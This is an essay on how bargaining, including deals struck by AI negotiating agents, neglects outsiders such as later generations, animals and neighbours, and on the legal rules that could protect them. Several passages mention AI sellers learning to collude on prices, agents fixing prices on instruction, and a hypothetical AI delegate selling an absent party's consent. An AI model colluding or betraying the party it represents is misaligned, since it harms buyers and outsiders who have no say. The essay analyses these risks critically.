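An AI can negotiate a deal while its own interests remain outside the bargain. In Anthropic's Project Deal, each Claude agent traded on behalf of an employee, and only the employee's gains counted. If the agents had any welfare of their own, the deals did not take it into account.

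Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs contract and property rights also does not cover an AI that is weak, useless and suffering, because the case rests on the danger that a powerful AI poses and the gains from trading with it. A theory of mutual advantage could also err in the opposite direction, by giving full standing to a powerful AI that feels nothing. These two errors are easier to overlook among humans, because most adults can both suffer and contribute, but designers could build AI systems that have one of these capacities entirely without the other.

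### Bargains between generations

People alive today can greatly affect people who will live in 200 years, who can do nothing to them in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that this lack of cooperation and exchange can make justice seem not to apply between them.

Gauthier thought future people were better placed than this suggests, because generations overlap. Each person cooperates with some younger people, who will cooperate with others younger still, so a chain of agreements connects the present to the distant future.

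The chain is weak, however. Suppose the first generation holds 100 units of a non-renewable resource, and each generation keeps half of what it receives and passes on the rest. The first gets 50, the second gets 25, and the seventh gets less than 1, although every pair of neighbours has split evenly. If the young always bargain hard enough to get 90%, the first generation keeps 10, but the twentieth still gets only about 1.4. Weikard (1997), in *Property Rights and Resource Allocation in an Overlapping Generations Model*, studied a social contract in which each generation renegotiates access to a resource, and found that later generations do badly whatever their bargaining power. Some harms also miss the early generations, as when a waste store leaks after 300 years and hurts nobody whose life overlapped with its builders' lives.

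Efficiency does not protect later generations either. Howarth and Norgaard (1990), in *Intergenerational resource rights, efficiency, and social optimality*, complained that economists often called a way of using up a resource "optimal" when they had shown only that it was efficient. In their model of two generations over three periods, each way of dividing the rights to the resource between the generations led to a different Pareto efficient outcome.

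Norgaard (1991), in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity*, gives figures from a later model of the same kind that Howarth prepared. The earlier generation lives in the first two periods and the later one in the last two. They have about 4 units of a resource that can run out, along with labour and produced capital. The model varies how much income the earlier generation passes on.

| Income passed on | Earlier generation's utility | Later generation's utility | Resource used in the last period |
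| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.28 | 0.81 |

The outcomes in all three rows are efficient. In the first, the markets work perfectly and the later generation is close to destitute, because the earlier one owned everything and gave nothing away. Correcting ordinary market failures would not move the economy from the first row to the second. Norgaard warns that correcting them can even speed up the use of a resource unless someone also protects the future.

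Many people blame discounting for this neglect. At 5% a year, sparing people a loss of $1 million in 200 years is worth only about $58 today. Norgaard thinks a society should first decide what it owes its successors, rather than start by choosing a lower rate, because the interest rate depends on how much the present generation passes on. In the model, the price of the resource nearly triples over the three periods if there is no transfer, and rises by only about 60% if the transfer is large.

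Better technology may make later generations richer anyway, and poor people today would then have little reason to save for them. Norgaard accepts that this optimism may be justified, but points out that it is a forecast about technology and does not follow from economic reasoning.

Another model in the same paper replaces fixed transfers with concern for the next generation. It follows twenty overlapping generations who live partly off a renewable resource, such as a forest. Each older generation adds a fraction of the younger one's utility to its own. If the fraction is 0.5, the resource stock falls from 2.00 to 0.41 by period 16, and consumption falls by about four fifths. At 0.75, consumption holds steady, and at 1.0 it grows. In this model, even parents who value their children's welfare at half their own leave very little to their distant descendants.

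### How concern adds up in a bargain

Concern for outsiders can achieve more when the people who feel it bargain well. In the example of the clean and dirty projects, where the dirty one brings A and B 12 instead of 10 and costs H 8, the pair choose the clean one once they give H a weight above a quarter. That weight is the sum of their separate concerns. If A counts each unit of H's loss as a loss of a to itself, and B counts it as a loss of b, the condition is

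a + b > 0.25

It doesn't matter which of them feels the concern. Say a is 0.3 and b is zero. If B alone could decide and the money were split evenly, B would choose the dirty project and get 6 instead of 5. But B needs A's consent, and A would want compensation for the distress the dirty project would cause it. Once A was compensated and the remaining gain was split evenly, each would be left with 4.8. The clean project gives each of them 5, so even the selfish B prefers it.

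The effect is larger when many parties each do a little of the harm. Suppose 100 firms can each save 0.02 by dumping waste, and each firm's waste harms H by 0.08. A firm deciding alone will stop only if its concern for H is above 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. If all 100 sign an agreement to stop, each gives up 0.02 and together they spare H a loss of 8, so any concern above 0.02 / 8 = 0.0025 is enough. Each firm cares about H as much as before, but by giving up 0.02 it now helps secure an agreement that prevents a hundred times as much harm.

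Concern for outsiders can also make a party easier to exploit. If B could build the dirty project without A, B could threaten to do so. A would then pay up to 2.4 to spare H, but would pay nothing if it were selfish.

### Moral public goods

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends this argument to whole societies. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or less poverty in distant countries. Nobody wants it enough to pay for it alone, but everyone may be better off by their own standards if they all pay. The economist Milton Friedman noticed the pattern, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano named it.

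Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with something that only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose copies. If they all agree to choose civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value rather than one, and ends up a thousand times better off.

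A second example puts prices on the choice. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and person i's utility is

u_i = √x_i + 0.025 · y_i + (5 × 10⁻¹²) · g

where x_i is what the person spends on basic needs, y_i is what they spend on private projects, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar of the person's own money adds 0.025 if it goes to private projects and almost nothing if it goes to the shared good. But under an agreement that binds everyone, each dollar the person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to them. That is twice as much as the private projects offer.

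| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement would need more than 5 billion people to have this effect, because each person values a private dollar 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Forethought concludes that a good future is more likely if many people share power and can act together, for instance through a government that taxes them to pay for goods they vote for.

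This result is the most hopeful one in the theory for those who cannot bargain. If the shared good is the welfare of animals or later generations, they could receive $99 trillion from people who would have given them nothing individually.

### Why people may still not pay

Everyone would like the others to pay, as with the eight neighbours of the dirty project. One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, a single refusal stops it, but requiring fewer signatures makes signing less attractive.

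Suppose a million people each promise $1, the contract takes effect if 900,000 sign, and each person has an independent 90% chance of signing. Each signature then has only about a 1 in 750 chance of deciding the outcome, and half the time the contract would take effect without it. Signing therefore makes sense only if success is worth at least about $380 to the signer. The thousandfold gain in the galaxy example would be enough, but the gains from most causes would not. Forethought modelled contracts like this and found that they usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous.

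More advanced agents might be worse at voluntarily funding animal welfare. An agent that can rewrite its own values has a reason to stop caring about animals before anyone asks it to contribute. Others would then leave it out of the contract and fund animal welfare without it, so the agent would get what it originally wanted without contributing. If every agent reasons this way, nobody contributes. Forethought therefore trusts taxation more than voluntary contracts, though it remains uncertain whether a better voluntary method exists.

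It also describes a more speculative solution called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is vast, it may contain huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but can never communicate. If one agent gives a dollar to the shared good, or keeps it, that is evidence that the others are doing the same. Free-riding would no longer make sense, and even a single ruler would have a reason to give. But the argument works only for agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what others choose, an approach many decision theorists reject, and who believe their choices are correlated with those of enough others.

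People's preferences may also differ from those in the example. Many people give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does, so an agreement that makes each dollar go further would not persuade them to give more. And if people care less about private spending as they get more of it, spreading wealth among people who cannot act together can reduce what goes to the shared good. This is because ten billion people would each satisfy their own wants first, while a single ruler has only one person's wants to satisfy.

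### What concern misses

All of these calculations multiply concern by the number of people who feel it. If nobody cares about a particular kind of outsider, the product is zero, however many people are bargaining and however well they do it. This could happen to creatures whose suffering people do not recognise, such as some invertebrates or some AI systems.

Mistaken beliefs can do almost as much damage as indifference. If A and B think the dirty project will harm H by only 1 when it will really harm H by 8, they will choose the clean project only if a + b is above 2. Each would have to care as much about H as about itself. People can also be wrong in the other direction. They may grow attached to a chatbot with a warm manner and ignore a program that sorts parcels, although warmth is poor evidence of which, if either, can suffer.

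People also tend to care more about those who are close or similar to them. Forethought gives the example of nationalists who value a benefit to their own nation a hundred times as much as one to the whole world. They would gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with ten billion people worldwide, so good coordination would take money away from the more universal cause. Similarly, an agreement among humans might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of minds could get more joy from the same resources.

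Some people wish others harm, which amounts to giving those others' interests a negative weight, and bargaining adds up these weights along with the positive ones. Forethought mentions a population that coordinates on punishing wrongdoers too severely, and notes that a group with a shared moral aim gives its enemies something to threaten. It does not expect such cases to be the norm, since most people's values do not directly oppose each other. That may be true among the people making the agreement, but their values may still directly oppose the interests of those outside it, such as their prisoners or livestock.

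### How people treat those with no say

Economists and psychologists have studied how much concern real negotiators show for people who cannot take part. In *Information, Strategic Behavior, and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1998), Güth and van Damme reported a bargaining game with a powerless third player. One player proposed how to divide 120 points among the three, with at least 5 for each. A second could accept or reject the division, and if they rejected it, all three got nothing.

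The proposers offered the second player a substantial share and the third player very little. The researchers found no rejection that they could clearly attribute to a low offer to the third player. This is weak evidence of indifference, because a rejection would have left the third player without even the minimum of 5. The proposers' small offers to the third player are better evidence, since the proposers could have offered more without risking the deal.

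People seem to care more about powerless people when they are not bargaining themselves. In Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), about 60% of uninvolved observers gave up some of their own money to punish a player who had shared less than half with someone powerless. Negotiators may have similar feelings but focus more on the person who can reject the deal.

Negotiation courses teach people to look for "win-win" agreements, which create value instead of just dividing it. In *Parasitic Integration* (1997), Gillespie and Bazerman pointed out that the two sides in a business negotiation can feel just as successful when they have taken the value from somebody who had no part in it.

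In 1993, Zeneca and the generic manufacturer Barr settled a dispute over Zeneca's patent on the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. A court had ruled the patent unenforceable, and Zeneca was appealing. Under the settlement, Zeneca paid Barr $21 million and let it sell tablets that Zeneca made, and Barr gave up its challenge. Both companies gained, but patients and insurers, who would have benefited from cheaper competing versions, had no part in the talks. They sued over the settlement and lost, and a federal appeals court upheld that result in 2005.

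Voting may make better use of the concern people have for those who cannot take part. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and no group could repay or punish an earlier one.

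When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. Yet of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted until the fourth. The researchers then started 20 new pools in which each group voted and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 survived in every generation.

Median voting helps because only three of the five members need to hold back, by choosing 10 or less, to preserve the pool. If each member has a 68% chance of holding back, at least three do so 81% of the time. Without a vote, if one greedy member is enough to ruin the pool, all five must hold back, which happens only 15% of the time. Voting also changed behaviour, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would take what they left. The share who held back rose to 88%, and at that rate at least three in five hold back 99% of the time.

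The vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three members followed a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the participants' choices, only 1.5% of those pools survived for 15 generations, compared with 84% under full voting. Similarly, a small concern was enough for the 100 firms only because all of them signed. The effect also weakened when members had to take less to sustain the pool. Each 10-percentage-point cut in the sustainable share lowered the chance of saving the pool by about 15 points.

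Hauser and colleagues also report that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, but that correlation could have many causes. The experiment is stronger evidence, but its voters knew exactly how much restraint would save the pool, and the later groups were people much like them. Real voters know much less about how a policy will affect people in 2200, and may care much less about fish.

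### Whether AI negotiators take account of outsiders

When people hand a negotiation to AI agents, some of this concern can be lost. Suppose Ann and Bob would each give H a weight of 0.15. If they negotiated in person, the weights would add up to 0.3 and they would build the clean project. But if they tell their agents only to get as much money as possible, faithful agents will build the dirty one. This happens because Ann and Bob left out a preference they would have acted on themselves, not because either has become more selfish.

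People may also be more willing to do wrong through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When people instead had a machine report for them and set its goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than 20% chose full honesty. The experimenters bore the loss and the task involved no bargaining, so the study shows only that vague instructions make it easier to ignore a loss to somebody else.

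There is little direct evidence of how AI negotiators treat outsiders. Project Deal and the experiments by Liang and Xu measured only what the parties gained. The agents that fixed prices and the teams that wrote unethical business plans acted against outsiders, but they had been instructed to pursue profit or a client's goals, so it is hard to tell how much weight they would give outsiders if left to choose.

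Researchers could measure that weight with the clean and dirty projects. They would offer two agents the choice repeatedly, raising the harm to H each time and keeping the dirty project's extra gain at 2. If the agents switched to the clean project when the harm passed 20, their combined weight on H would be 2 / 20 = 0.1. Repeating the test with H as a neighbour, a later generation, a flock of hens or another AI system would show whose losses the agents ignore. Researchers could also give the agents' owners the same choices, and the difference between the two weights would show how much concern for H was lost when the owners delegated the decision.

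## Rules that protect people outside the bargain

Parties who care about outsiders may spare them some harm, but some of that concern can be lost when AI agents do the bargaining. Laws can protect outsiders without relying on anyone's goodwill. A government can give outsiders a right that the parties have to buy, charge the parties for the harm they do, ban certain deals, or appoint someone to represent those who are absent. All of these methods depend on somebody having the right information, and none works in every case.

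### Rights to refuse and rights to be paid

In the example of the clean and dirty projects, the dirty one brings A and B 2 more than the clean one, but H loses 8. H lost nothing once H had a right to be left alone. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) that the law can protect such a right in more than one way. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to override the right must get the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can override it without consent if they pay an amount set by a court or another official.

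When the dirty project gains A and B only 2, either rule leads them to build the clean one, provided the court would set the payment close to 8. The rules lead to different results when the dirty project is more valuable. Suppose it brings A and B 20, and the clean one still brings them 10. The dirty project is then efficient for the three together, since its total is 20 − 8 = 12.

| Protection for H | A and B | H | Government |
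| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | −8 | 0 |
| Property rule, with a price of 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Liability rule, with a payment of 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge of 8 paid to the government | 12 | −8 | 8 |

A court that enforces a property rule does not need to know how much H would lose, because H decides what price to accept. But the rule works badly when many people hold the right. Suppose H is again eight neighbours who would lose 1 each, and any one of them can stop the project. If each asks for 1.5, the total is 12, so A and B will give up an extra gain of 10 rather than pay, and the neighbours will get nothing. Under a liability rule, A and B would pay them 8 and go ahead.

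Under a liability rule, the court may get the amount wrong. A court that counts the fall in the price of H's house, but not H's attachment to it, might award 1.5. A and B would then build the dirty project even if it gains them only 2, leaving H 6.5 worse off. H also has to sue and prove who caused the harm. If H's chance of winning the full 8 is below one in four, A and B expect to pay less than 2 and will still build the project.

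*Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows both the appeal and the limits of a liability rule. Neighbours of a cement plant in New York sued over its dust and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and a lower court had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. The state's highest court let the plant keep running if the company paid for those losses. If the neighbours had had a right to refuse, each could have held out for a large part of the plant's value. But the company had to pay only the neighbours who had sued, not the other people who breathed the dust.

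Calabresi and Melamed also described a rule that lets outsiders stop a harmful activity if they compensate the people doing it. An Arizona court reached the same solution that year when it ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a growing retirement town but made the town's developer pay for the move. Under this rule, H could stop the dirty project by paying A and B the 2 they would lose.

Finally, the law can forbid people to sell a right. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, Taney wants to sell land to Chase, a polluter. The sale would lower the value of neighbouring land owned by Marshall. If there are many such neighbours, they will struggle to organise, and a court will struggle to value their losses. Forbidding sales to polluters may then be the cheapest way to protect them.

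### A charge equal to the harm

The first two rules help H only if H refuses consent or sues, but a charge, the remedy economists associate with Pigou, can deter A and B even if H does nothing. If A and B must pay 8 to build the dirty project, they keep only 12 − 8 = 4 from it. The clean project brings them 10, so they build that instead.

The official who sets the charge needs to know the harm but not how much the parties would gain. Here even a poor estimate is enough, because any charge above 2 makes A and B choose the clean project. Accuracy matters more when the numbers are closer. If the dirty project is worth 6 to A and B and the official estimates the harm at 4, they will build it and the total will fall by 2. If it is worth 10 to them and the official estimates the harm at 12, they will give up a project that would have raised the total by 2.

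Easy bargaining can also lead to the less efficient project even when the charge exactly equals the harm. In the case in the table, the dirty project is efficient, and A and B keep 12 after paying the charge. H still loses 8, so H would pay A and B to build the clean project instead, and they would accept anything above 2. If H pays 5, A and B end with 15 and H with −5. Both sides prefer this, but the government loses the 8 it would have collected, and the total drops from 12 to 10. James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine identified this problem in *Externality* (1962). It has rarely mattered in practice because people harmed by pollution seldom manage to make such offers, but AI agents could make these offers more common.

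Giving the 8 to H would solve the problem, because H would no longer have a reason to pay anyone. But full compensation can make people careless. If H could avoid the whole loss by spending 3 on an air filter, H would buy the filter if the government kept the money, but might not if H received it.

If the harm could be very large, the charge also has to come before it happens. Suppose the dirty project has a one in 100 chance of causing a loss of 800, which is 8 on average, and the company that runs it owns only 100. If the company pays only after an accident, it expects to pay 1 and will go ahead for a gain of 2. An advance charge of 8, or compulsory insurance at that price, would stop it. But someone then has to estimate the chance of an accident, and estimates for a disaster that has never happened may differ by a factor of a hundred. Nor could any payment compensate the victims if the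 accident killed everyone.

### Bans on some bargains

Competition law makes some agreements illegal, so officials don't have to put a price on each one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but since 1911 the courts have read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. They normally treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its effects, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements.

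To punish a price-fixing cartel, a prosecutor must find the agreement and prove it, but doesn't need to know exactly how much buyers lost. In the earlier example, two sellers raised their price from 10 to 55 and gained 2,025 at their customers' expense. US law lets customers who overpaid sue for three times their loss, or 6,075. If the customers win only one time in five, the sellers expect to pay 1,215 and still profit. Damages alone deter the cartel only if its chance of losing is above one in three, so below that, deterrence has to come from fines and prison sentences. Customers who stopped buying at the higher price lost another 1,012.5 in total, and usually can't claim any of it.

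Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production, distribution or technical progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must also restrict competition no more than necessary, and must not eliminate it. The European Commission interprets "fair share" to mean that consumers' benefit must at least make up for any harm the restriction causes them.

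This test protects buyers, but not necessarily anyone else. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority assessed a plan by supermarkets, farmers and meat processors to stop selling the cheapest chicken and sell only birds raised in better conditions. It estimated that the plan would add €1.46 to the price of a kilogram of fillet, and that shoppers valued the improvements at €0.82, so it concluded that the plan did not qualify for the exception. The chickens' welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. More recent EU guidelines accept benefits outside the market in question, but only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the consumers who pay.

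Competition law would not touch the dirty project either, since A and B could build it without restricting competition at all.

### Pricing software and AI agents

Competitors can now fix prices without speaking to each other, by relying on the same software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their rents and that it used the data to help them all charge more. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would let the company train its software on competing landlords' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

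The cases have continued since then. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm update, reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord between July and September. A federal court also let a group of states continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a similar suit against hotels in Atlantic City. The customers alleged that competing hotels gave current, private data to the same pricing platform, knew their rivals were doing so, and nearly always charged the price it recommended. The court held that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed, but the customers still have to prove them. In 2025 another appeals court had ruled against customers of Las Vegas hotels, which had not shared confidential information through their pricing software. In September Daniel Glad,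 a Justice Department official, advised companies to "know what data go in" to their pricing tools and where the results go, according to Morrison Foerster.

This approach works when competitors pool secrets. It would not catch AI sellers who see only each other's public prices and still learn to keep them high, as some did in experiments. A law against high prices would catch them, but officials would then have to decide the right price, which the ban was meant to avoid.

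France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the market for AI agents in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May. Companies and others it consulted warned that agents could collude if they began taking part in price negotiations, according to the press release *AI agents*. Shopping agents that can complete a purchase were not yet available in France, so the authority had no cases to study.

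Its recommendations are mostly about competition between the companies that supply agents. It recommends that regulators fully enforce existing laws and try guidance before new rules. It also recommends that companies make it easy for users to switch agents and develop open technical standards that no dominant firm controls. These measures would help a customer whose agent serves its developer's interests. They would do less about collusion, and open standards might make it easier for rival sellers' agents to talk to each other. The authority said that the opinion does not commit it to any view in future cases.

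### Representatives for people who are absent

Some outsiders cannot exercise their rights themselves. Courts deal with this by appointing guardians to act for young children and for adults who cannot make their own decisions. If an adult once had firm views, the guardian can try to follow them. Otherwise the guardian has to judge what would be best for the person, and a court can replace a guardian who does this badly.

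Wales has a similar office for people who are not yet born. Under a 2015 law, the Welsh government appoints a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to, and must publish its response. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a new stretch of motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The road would also have cost well over £1 billion and damaged wetlands, and both counted against it, so it is unclear how much difference the commissioner made.

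The commissioner has no veto and no money to pay anyone to change a plan. If H had such a representative, A and B would have to listen to an objection and explain themselves, but they could still build the dirty project. The office also depends on the government whose decisions it examines. In 2001, Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations, who could ask for more time to study bills. It did not appoint another after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations and later made the post a deputy ombudsman's.

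Splitting the power to appoint representatives makes them less dependent on one side. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two people act for it. The government nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other.

AI delegates could extend this kind of representation to many more decisions. A human commissioner can review a few large projects a year, whereas an AI delegate for later generations or farm animals could read every planning application and file any objections within minutes. It could also take part when other agents negotiate too fast for a person to follow.

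But a delegate that costs little to run still needs instructions, and those it represents cannot give them. If a farming ministry instructs the delegate for hens, the delegate may ask only for cages that make hens lay more eggs. If an animal charity instructs it, the delegate may oppose all farming. Either could sincerely claim to speak for the hens, and the hens cannot dismiss a delegate that represents them badly. A legislature could set the delegate's aims in public, using evidence from animal scientists, though it would still have to decide how much a hen's suffering matters. A court could hear complaints from both farmers and charities.

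The delegate might also make its own deal. Suppose it can consent to the dirty project on H's behalf, and A and B offer its operator 1 for that consent. The same problem arises when an inspector takes a share for passing careless work. The law could require every payment to go to H, but H is a hen, so it is not obvious how to pay it. Outsiders who cannot use money may be safer with a right that nobody can sell than with one their delegate can sell.

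Researchers could test how well such delegates predict what later people want. They could give a delegate only the information available in 1985, ask it to represent the people of 2025 in a decision about coastal building, and compare its demands with what people living on that coast say now. A poor match would be a strong reason not to rely on the delegate, though a good match would not prove that it could represent the people of 2200.

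### Personal agents for everyone

Many outsiders are adults who know what they want and are left out only because including them costs too much. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes including them by giving everyone a personal AI agent. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In one of the essay's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent has announced a price for driving diesel vehicles down the street. The truck's agent either pays the family and their neighbours or chooses another road. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a joint price.

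This would remove the cost of organising, which prevented joint action by the million people who stood to lose $8 each from a project. But a coalition still has to stop its members from leaving the work to others or asking for too much. Krier suggests a bargaining club for homeowners who might sell their consent to a developer. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the figures into a single offer, and everyone gets the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by entering their true figure.

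That is hard to achieve if every owner also has to agree. Suppose a developer would pay ten owners up to 100 in total. Nine would accept 5 each and one needs 20, so their losses come to 65 and the project is worth building. If everyone must agree and gets the same price, the developer has to pay 20 each, or 200 in total, and the project fails. If the club instead pays each owner the amount they entered, it needs only 65, but every owner has a reason to enter a higher figure. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, in a model where people's valuations are private and anyone can refuse, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even if agreement would benefit everyone. Faster negotiation does not solve this, because people still have a reason to misstate their valuations.

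Krier would also make owners who name a high price pay a regular tax on it, so that exaggerating costs them money. Any coalition that blocks a project would have to reimburse the people who lose by the refusal, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This reimbursement rule could stop a few owners from holding up housing that thousands need, but it also changes who holds the right. If H could refuse the dirty project only by reimbursing A and B for their lost 2, H would be in the same position as the Arizona developer who had to pay for the feedlot's move.

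Coalitions might also violate competition law. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. Residents selling their consent to pollution are not in business in the same way, so a court might treat them differently. But Krier's plan would probably need a law exempting them.

Krier leaves several tasks to the state. Courts have to enforce the agents' contracts. Voters and legislatures have to decide who starts with which rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would begin with the rights in existing law. Some questions would be decided by an equally weighted vote instead of going to the highest bidder. The state would also ban actions that could cause a catastrophe, such as building a dangerous pathogen, because a person who wants to release one is not somebody to bargain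 with.

### Unequal agents and missing generations

One objection is that richer people will have better agents. Krier replies that agents will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give people vouchers for agents until then. The comparison with phones is weak because, as discussed earlier, a negotiating agent may get worse terms when the other side upgrades. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's website, which published the essay, also worried that a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system itself.

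Giving everyone an equally capable agent would not make their offers equal either, because poorer people may accept less money for the same harm. Suppose a truck can use either of two streets, and its fumes would do the same harm in both. Families in the richer street ask for 10 to let it through and families in the poorer street ask for 2, so the truck always takes the poorer street. The deal is efficient because the poorer families, given how little they have, prefer the payment to clean air. Krier acknowledges this effect of wealth with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply, and concludes that the initial distribution of rights is a constitutional choice. Giving people vouchers for agents does not change that distribution.

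Another reader doubted that companies would find it worthwhile to bargain with every customer, and expected large intermediaries to bargain on customers' behalf instead. People would then depend on how well these intermediaries represented them, as they do now with unions and consumer groups.

The proposal also has no obvious place for anyone who cannot instruct an agent. Personal agents learn the wishes of living people, so later generations and animals would count only as far as those people cared about them. Lower bargaining costs could even make their position worse, because high costs can protect them by accident. Suppose a company would gain 20 from a waste store that harms today's residents by 5 and will harm later residents by 30 when it leaks. If bargaining with today's residents costs 17, the company drops the plan. If agents reduce that cost to almost nothing, the company can pay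 the residents 10 and build the store. The company then gains 10, today's residents gain 5, and later residents lose 30.

The risk of harmful deals is a good reason to settle the rights of absent people before bargaining becomes easy, but not to keep bargaining difficult in general, because that would also block useful deals. A rule requiring the company to deposit 30 in advance for later repairs would have stopped the store, however easy or difficult the bargaining was.

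### Rules for markets where agents trade

Governments and platforms could protect outsiders by setting rules for the markets in which agents trade, rather than deal by deal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how much such a market should connect to the ordinary economy. A partly separate market, perhaps with its own currency, would make it harder for a crash among fast-moving agents to spread to everyone else. A completely sealed market would be useless because agents could not buy anything for their users.

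Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of the market's currency and letting agents bid for shared resources such as computing time. They aim for an outcome in which nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own, a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. This would reduce the advantage of wealth, though they accept that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and that people without agents would need some other protection. The test compares only the bidders, so an outcome could pass it even if a winning bid paid for something that poisoned H's river.

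Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of enforcement. AI overseers would flag suspicious transactions as they happen, automated judges could freeze accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases using records that nobody can alter. When several agents cause harm together, the law could hold the group responsible, as it does a company. These plans are sensible for fraud, but an overseer can detect harm to an outsider only if somebody has told it which outsiders to look for and how to measure what happens to them. The paper recommends trials in controlled settings but does not report any.

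Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), propose intervening earlier, when people choose which agent to use. A mediator, such as the platform that hosts a negotiation, could limit the choice of models or offer discounts for a recommended pair. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated the effects from existing data on how 13 older models bargain with each other. They compared each measure with letting each side pick the model that was best for itself. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one outdated Gemini model. Recommendations backed by vouchers would raise it by 30%, and the vouchers would cost the platform about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

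Those gains go to the two bargainers. If they were two sellers agreeing on a price, the same method would search for the pair of models that formed the most profitable cartel. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can affect people outside the negotiation, and suggest modelling them as extra players. The mediator would then have to know who these people are and what they lose, as the official who sets a charge must.

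Neither proposal includes a measurement of its effect on collusion. The best evidence that market rules can reduce collusion comes from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The instructions not to collude failed, but they also tried publishing a set of rules and having a separate program penalise sellers when it found evidence of coordination. Severe collusion fell from 50% of the simulated markets to about 6%. The result suggests that penalties work better than instructions, as cartel theory would predict. But the researchers designed the market and could see everything in it, whereas a real regulator would have to detect coordination between sellers who had reason to hide it.

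### The agreement to slow AI development

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agreement protects outsiders or exploits them. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to jointly slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California.

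*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The customers argue that a subscription pays for ongoing improvements as well as access to a model, so they get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly and charge the same price. They want triple damages and an order to end the agreement. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, but say that it has already changed the companies' plans.

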